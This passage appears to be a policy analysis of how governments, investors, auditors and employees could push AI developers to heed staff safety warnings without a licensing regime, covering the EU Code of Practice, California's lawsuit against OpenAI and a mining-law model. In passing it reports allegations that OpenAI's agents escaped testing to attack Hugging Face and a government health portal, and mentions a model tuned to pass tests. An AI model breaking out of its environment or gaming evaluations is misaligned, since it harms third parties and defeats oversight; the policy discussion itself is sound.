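These groups have no right to enter a company or demand its records, and telling them a secret can be risky. Conversations with a lawyer are normally privileged, but conversations with a support group's other staff may not be. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also protects disclosures to lawyers but not to non-profits. The engineer should speak to a lawyer before she describes the server in any detail. An outside expert can tell her that her worry is reasonable, but only someone with access to the company's systems can check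 whether the connection is open.

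## How could a speak-up duty be enforced on AI developers without a licence?

Governments can already pressure AI developers that hold no licence, but most of their tools work slowly, depend on the company's consent, or help one punished employee at a time. The European Union has put something close to the NRC's policy into a voluntary code, and California is trying a consumer protection lawsuit. US mining law may be a better model than either, because federal inspectors can order miners out of a dangerous mine without having licensed it.

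### What a licence adds

A reactor licence gives the NRC ongoing access to the plant and the power to set conditions on the operator and prevent a closed plant from restarting. One standard condition, 10 CFR 50.54(f), requires the operator to answer questions under oath whenever the NRC needs the answers to decide whether to change or revoke the licence. The NRC can therefore ask whether staff are afraid to raise safety concerns without first proving a violation or going to court.

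A licence also affects which side delay hurts. While the NRC considered whether Millstone's staff trusted their managers again, the plant's owner was losing money. An AI developer sued by a state can keep training models until a judge orders it to stop, so delay favours the company.

| Tool | Who can use it | How fast it works | Does it reach a fearful workplace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | NRC | Days to months | Yes |
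| EU Code of Practice | European AI Office | Weeks for information, probably months for anything more | Yes, at companies that signed |
| California lawsuit | Attorney general, some private parties | Often years, unless the company settles | Only through a broad order or a settlement |
| Outside audit | An auditor, usually hired by the company | Usually yearly | Only if the auditor questions staff |
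| Government contract | The agency that is buying | Quickly when a contract is signed or renewed | Only if the contract covers it |
| Investor disclosure | SEC, shareholders | Years | Indirectly |
| Collective action | Employees | Days for a petition, months or years for a legal case | Yes, if enough people dare to join |
| White House accord | The companies and the White House | Unknown | Apparently not |

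### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The nearest equivalent of the NRC's 1996 policy is Measure 8.3 in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" among the people who manage serious risks from their models. The measure gives seven indicators of such a culture:

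1. Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's risk framework to staff.
2. Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk.
3. People who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know where to raise them, and understand the framework.
5. Staff actively use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
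6. The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
7. The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about these risks. Retaliation includes negative evaluations and a hostile work environment.

The fourth indicator goes further than the nuclear rules, which don't require surveys. The fifth covers what happens to a concern after someone raises it, which the Right to Warn letter left out. However, heavy use of a channel is as hard to interpret as the NRC's counts of allegations.

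The list is less binding than it seems. The Code calls the items "examples of indicators" and joins them with "and/or", so a company that never surveys its staff could cite the other six instead.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, but xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The Commission's first list of signatories included no leading Chinese developer.

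If two employees of an AI developer tell the European AI Office that managers ignore their warnings, the office can use the powers it has had since August 2026 to demand the company's latest staff survey and its records of how it handled reports. The Commission can fine the company if its answer is misleading. This is close to what the NRC did at the University of Missouri's reactor.

The Commission can't fine a company just for having a bad culture. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it doesn't mention whether staff feel free to speak up. The Commission would have to show that employees' silence had led the company to break one of the Act's requirements. It has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it considers their commitments when setting fines, so ignoring Measure 8.3 could still count against a company.

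The Act also has its own version of the NRC's confirmatory order. If a developer in talks with the office offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A company could offer annual independent surveys, for example, and would then face a fine if it stopped running them. The Commission does not seem to have used this power yet, or to have acted against anyone over Measure 8.3.

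### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, this was the first state suit over the cyberattacks by the company's models. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". He alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

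Bonta's two claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither creates a duty to listen to staff. The allegations about culture help him argue that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, but to win he still has to connect the culture to something these laws forbid, such as misleading or endangering the public. The unfair competition law does cover "unlawful" business practices, so the state can use it to enforce other laws, including the Labor Code's ban on retaliation. But Bonta would then have to prove that OpenAI had broken those laws, probably by showing what it did to particular employees.

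OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the AP that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also denied that OpenAI had stonewalled the investigation, and said it had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe (Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state disagrees about the severity, pointing to an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health portal in June, and no court has ruled on any of these claims.

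#### What a judge could order

Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and any profits OpenAI made from the conduct. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained unfairly, and each defendant to pay $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If a judge counted each of the 80 losses of control once against each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. But judges can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh. The total was that high because the company had sent out so many misleading materials.

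The injunction matters more for the workplace. California's unfair competition law lets a judge make any order necessary to prevent an unlawful practice, including appointing a receiver. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards. If Bonta proved that the monitoring failed partly because staff were afraid to speak up, he could ask for an independent overseer to interview staff, as Little Harbor Consultants did at Millstone. A judge might well refuse, because an order to stop misleading the public or to isolate tests from the internet would fit the two claims better.

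Even a similar order would have less force than Millstone's. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), OpenAI announced its pause in training on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served a subpoena. OpenAI decided when to restart, whereas Northeast Utilities needed a vote of the Commission. Intentionally violating an injunction under the unfair competition law carries a civil penalty of up to $6,000 a day for a continuing violation, which is too small to deter OpenAI much. The judge could also hold the company in contempt, which it would take more seriously.

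The case could take a long time. Santa Clara County sued lead paint makers for public nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled in 2019. That case was unusually slow, and Bonta could ask for a preliminary injunction. Even so, OpenAI will probably replace its current models well before any trial.

A settlement is the most likely way for this case to change how OpenAI treats its staff. The two sides could agree on surveys, an outside monitor and deadlines for answering concerns, without Bonta having to prove that the law requires them. Federal regulators have made such agreements work to some extent. Facebook accepted a 20-year privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission in 2012, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. Facebook held no licence, but its earlier agreement made the second offence much more expensive. The FTC is now investigating the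 AI industry, though Myrow notes that these investigations can take years.

But a settlement would also reduce what outsiders learn. Ho says the other possible benefit of the suit is a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents and testimony from the other. A settlement could keep staff emails about safety private when they might have come out at a trial.

#### When investigators ask for names

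The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office encouraged anyone with relevant information to contact it. Alabama took a riskier approach by subpoenaing the names of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The state has good reason to ask, because those employees could explain what executives knew. But to comply, OpenAI would have to compile a list of its internal critics, some of whom may have spoken up on the understanding that nobody outside their team would know.

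An attorney general investigating whether managers ignored warnings could first ask for the warnings, with names removed, and the replies. Investigators could then invite staff to come forward through their own lawyers. Without such precautions, the investigation itself could discourage staff from speaking up.

Lawsuits can also discourage companies from being candid. Bonta relied partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and the company's lawyers may now want to disclose less. When the NRC decides on a penalty, it normally gives credit to a licensee that found and fixed the problem itself. A state settlement could give similar credit for problems that staff report and the company fixes.

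#### A chance California already had

The 2025 agreement in which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, let OpenAI restructure requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report. His consent was the closest thing to a licence that OpenAI had ever needed. A requirement for staff surveys would have fitted well in the same agreement, but Bonta had that opportunity only because OpenAI had started as a non-profit, and Meta and Google need no such permission.

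Private groups have also sued. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other organisations brought a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026)). They don't have to wait for an official to act, and their case covers five developers at once. Unlike the attorney general, they must show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. They argue that the developers can't control their systems at all, so better handling of staff concerns would not satisfy the groups.

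### Auditors

Illinois's law on frontier developers, SB 315, provides for outside audits. California dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so the law only requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they use outside assessors. The laws California passed in September 2026 on certifying evaluators and registering auditors deal mainly with who does the checking.

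An auditor normally checks whether a company has done what it promised. If the company promised in its framework to test a monitor every week, she can look for the test records. But she won't learn that the testers are afraid to report failures unless she talks to them, and she may have no reason to if the framework doesn't mention staff. A legislature could fix this by requiring audits to include an anonymous staff survey and confidential interviews, with the results going to both the company and the attorney general.

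The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. At Millstone the company also paid Little Harbor Consultants, but the NRC had to approve the choice. A state could require similar approval for AI developers' auditors without licensing anyone.

Yearly audits would also be too slow for a warning like the one OpenAI's executives received a few months before the Hugging Face attack. Audits would be better at finding patterns, such as a team where nobody has reported a problem for a year.

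### Government contracts

Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that accept a speak-up duty, and no company has a right to a contract. The US Department of Energy has tried something similar at its nuclear sites. Private contractors run most of these sites, many of which have no NRC licence, so the department sets its expectations through its own rules and contracts.

The Department of Energy's results are discouraging. In 2010, at the Hanford site in Washington state, the contractor URS removed an engineer, Walter Tamosaitis, from a project to build a nuclear waste treatment plant after he raised technical concerns. A federal safety board concluded the next year that the project's safety culture was flawed, and the department began assessing work environments at its sites. In 2016 GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the department had let many contractors assess themselves using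 unreliable methods. The department had also issued only two notices of violation for retaliation in 20 years.

An agency that depends on a contractor's work may not want to penalise it. This would be a problem with AI too, because agencies want the best models and only a few companies make them. The government may also use its buying power for purposes other than enforcing a speak-up duty. In February 2026 President Trump showed how quickly it can do so when he punished Anthropic for refusing to drop limits on military uses by telling agencies to stop using its products.

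A law on federal contractors' employees, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, may already protect some AI staff from retaliation. It covers those who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to certain officials, a member of Congress, or a manager responsible for investigating it. An employee of a developer that sells to the government could plausibly use it, even if the danger breaks no law. The company might argue that the danger has to concern the contract, and the law excludes some disclosures about work for intelligence agencies. The employee would complain to the contracting agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate.

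Section 4712 covers individual acts of retaliation. To cover the workplace as a whole, an agency would have to add terms to its contracts, such as a requirement for an annual survey by someone the agency approves. It could also withhold part of the payment unless the company dealt with concerns on time. The duty would end with the contract and would not apply to developers that sell nothing to the government.

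### Investors

Securities law may have more effect as developers sell shares to the public, because companies have to tell investors about important risks and shareholders can sue those that hide them. Irreplaceable Education Fund points out that in November 2026 Anthropic warned in its registration statement that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. A company can publish that warning and still ignore its engineers' safety concerns, so investors would learn more from how many concerns staff raised and how long managers took to answer them.

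The SEC has come close to requiring companies to track employees' complaints. In 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle an SEC case. The SEC said the company had no adequate system for collecting and analysing complaints about workplace misconduct, so executives couldn't judge whether investors needed to know about them. The SEC did not have to prove that Activision had misled anyone about the complaints. The case also involved separation agreements that required former employees to tell the company if the SEC contacted them.

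The same reasoning could apply to safety warnings at a listed AI developer. If engineers' concerns never reach the people who write its public filings, the company can't know whether its account of the risks is accurate. But the SEC would be stretching its powers. When it used this reasoning before, Commissioner Hester Peirce objected that it was using disclosure rules to manage companies. The SEC also can't decide whether a model test was safe.

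Shareholders can sometimes obtain a reporting channel by suing a company's directors. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, investors sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. In the 2021 settlement, insurers paid the company $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to appoint an ombudsperson to whom some employees could take concerns. In 2024 an expert panel working for the Federal Aviation Administration reported that some Boeing employees still hesitated to raise safety concerns because they feared retaliation. They hesitated even though Boeing also had a strong safety regulator, so a channel that investors negotiate at an AI company is unlikely to be enough by itself.

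### Staff acting together

AI staff don't need an agency's permission to organise, and they have more bargaining power than most workers. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed. He returned within days. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a military AI contract after thousands of employees protested.

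The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer could not dismiss seven machinists for walking out of a freezing workshop. The Act should also protect several engineers who together ask their company to promise not to punish people who report problems, because that request concerns working conditions. This protection is useful because the engineers can make the request before anyone has suffered retaliation.

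The law protects staff much less when they complain about dangers to other people. In *Orchard Park Health Care Center* (2004), the National Labor Relations Board held that the law did not protect nursing home staff who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because their complaint concerned the patients rather than their own working conditions. A group warning that a model could help terrorists might also be unprotected. They would have a better case if they also demanded changes to their own jobs, such as the right to refuse to run an unsafe test. The law also allows employers to punish staff for some public attacks on their products, even when several employees make them together.

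Supervisors have no such protection, and some senior researchers who lead teams probably count as supervisors. An employee has six months to file a charge. If she wins, she can get her job and lost pay back, but the Board can't fine the company. For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases.

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives might well have had this protection, at least if they were not supervisors and their email concerned working conditions as well as the public. It would have stopped the company from punishing them, but it would not have required the company to pause the tests. A petition with hundreds of names might have achieved that, but people are less likely to sign one in workplaces where they're frightened, which are also the workplaces that most need collective action.

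### Can the industry police itself?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined. The accord, which NPR calls nonbinding, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the September 2026 Forbes article "White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs". None of these commitments directly covers staff who raise concerns, although an auditor or board committee could ask about them.

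Supporters of self-regulation can point to the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Besides sharing incident reports, INPO sends a team of experienced operators to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends days watching work and interviewing staff, then gives the plant a confidential rating. INPO shares the ratings with other nuclear chief executives, so a company with a poorly rated plant is embarrassed in front of its peers. INPO also treats an environment for raising concerns as one of the traits of a healthy nuclear safety culture.

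INPO relies on more than peer pressure. An insurer owned by the industry takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums, and the NRC can act if a company ignores INPO. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO knew early about problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and tried for years to get its managers to fix them. They changed little until the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. INPO then criticised the company's leadership so severely that its top executives left.

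AI companies have no equivalent of the insurer or the regulator. If Anthropic is right that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe, insurers are unlikely to start inspecting AI companies soon. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, shares information about threats and weaknesses but does not send teams to inspect its members or rate their workplaces.

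Nuclear companies also had less reason to keep secrets from each other. Most of them sold electricity in their own territories when they founded INPO, so lending an engineer to another plant did little to help a competitor. They also knew that an accident at any reactor could turn the public against all of them. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. After the Hugging Face attack they may feel more exposed to each other's mistakes, but few would want a rival's staff to interview their engineers.

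A version of INPO for AI could avoid this by hiring its own inspectors and sharing only general lessons. It would still need someone with legal power to whom it could refer a company that refused to improve. The accord could move in this direction if Congress made the audits compulsory and gave an agency the power to act on them. At present, a signatory that breaks its promises seems to risk only bad publicity.

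### The case for and against a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities". Two years later he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous".

A licence would give a regulator leverage before anything went wrong. Before a much larger training run, the regulator could require a developer to show that staff had raised their concerns about the previous one and that managers had answered them. The regulator wouldn't need to prove that a particular warning was right. A company that refused to hand over its survey results would have to wait, as Millstone's owner did. Licence fees could also pay for inspectors who understand the technology.

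It would make sense to license the company instead of each model. A reactor operates for decades, so the NRC can spend years reviewing its design. Developers replace models within months and change them constantly during training, but the company itself changes more slowly. A licence could set conditions for how the company tests models, handles warnings and treats staff, without requiring separate approval for every update.

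One objection to licences is that they protect established companies. OpenAI and Google could afford to apply, but a university or a small company releasing an open model might not, and large developers would lobby the agency that regulated them. Requiring licences only above a high threshold of computing power would spare most small organisations, but the threshold would need regular revision because companies keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Developers might also move some work abroad, which isn't possible for a nuclear plant.

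Political control is a more serious problem now than when Altman first testified, because of how the president has treated the NRC since 2025. A government that could withdraw an AI licence could use the threat to influence a model's answers about politics, or to make a company accept military work. Congress could give an AI agency's leaders fixed terms and let courts review its decisions, but the NRC had both protections and neither stopped the president from treating it this way.

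Regulators also hesitate to use their strongest powers. The NRC hesitated to shut down Davis-Besse, which was only one reactor among more than 100. An AI agency would have to decide whether to stop one of a handful of companies that many businesses and parts of the government rely on.

#### Stopping the work without a licence

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 shows that much of this enforcement power doesn't require an operating licence. Federal inspectors must examine every underground mine at least four times a year, without warning. A miner can ask for an extra inspection, and the government keeps her name from the operator. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, he orders everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix it. The operator can challenge the order after the miners have left.

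If a miner is fired for speaking up, the Act also has the Labor Department ask for the miner to be reinstated while the case continues, unless the complaint is frivolous. A nuclear engineer has to win a hearing before getting their job back.

A similar law could let AI inspectors suspend a single test environment. If the engineer with the suspicious server reported it, an inspector could visit, confirm that the internet connection was open, and stop tests in that environment until the company closed the connection, while the rest of the company carried on working. This would be far easier to justify than revoking a licence, so an inspector would be more likely to do it. Congress would have to define "imminent danger" for software and allow a quick appeal in case the inspector was wrong.

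The comparison with mining is imperfect because mine operators need federal approval for their ventilation and roof-support plans, so the government controls some of their work in advance. Frequent inspections also haven't always overcome miners' fear of reporting hazards. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, federal investigators found that the operator had intimidated miners who might have reported hazards and had warned crews underground when inspectors arrived. A law for AI would therefore need to let inspectors interview employees confidentially and see survey results, as well as examine the equipment.

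#### What Congress is considering

No leading federal proposal combines these powers with a duty toward staff. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes close to a licence. Developers would have to join an Energy Department testing program before deploying advanced systems or face fines of at least $1 million a day. But the bill focuses on testing models. An employee who knew that a company had tuned a model to pass the tests would have to rely on other laws for protection.

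In the House, Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, and her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, according to Politico's account, the new version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement. The auditors could usefully ask whether staff feel free to object, since fewer people would be involved in the work and able to notice a mistake.

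The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so California could probably keep SB 53's internal reporting rules, and Illinois its audits. Companies would still have to follow different rules in different states, which is one of the main reasons developers want a single federal law.

Trahan will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January, but she may find more support. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. That power would cover deployment, but the Hugging Face attack came from models that OpenAI was still testing.
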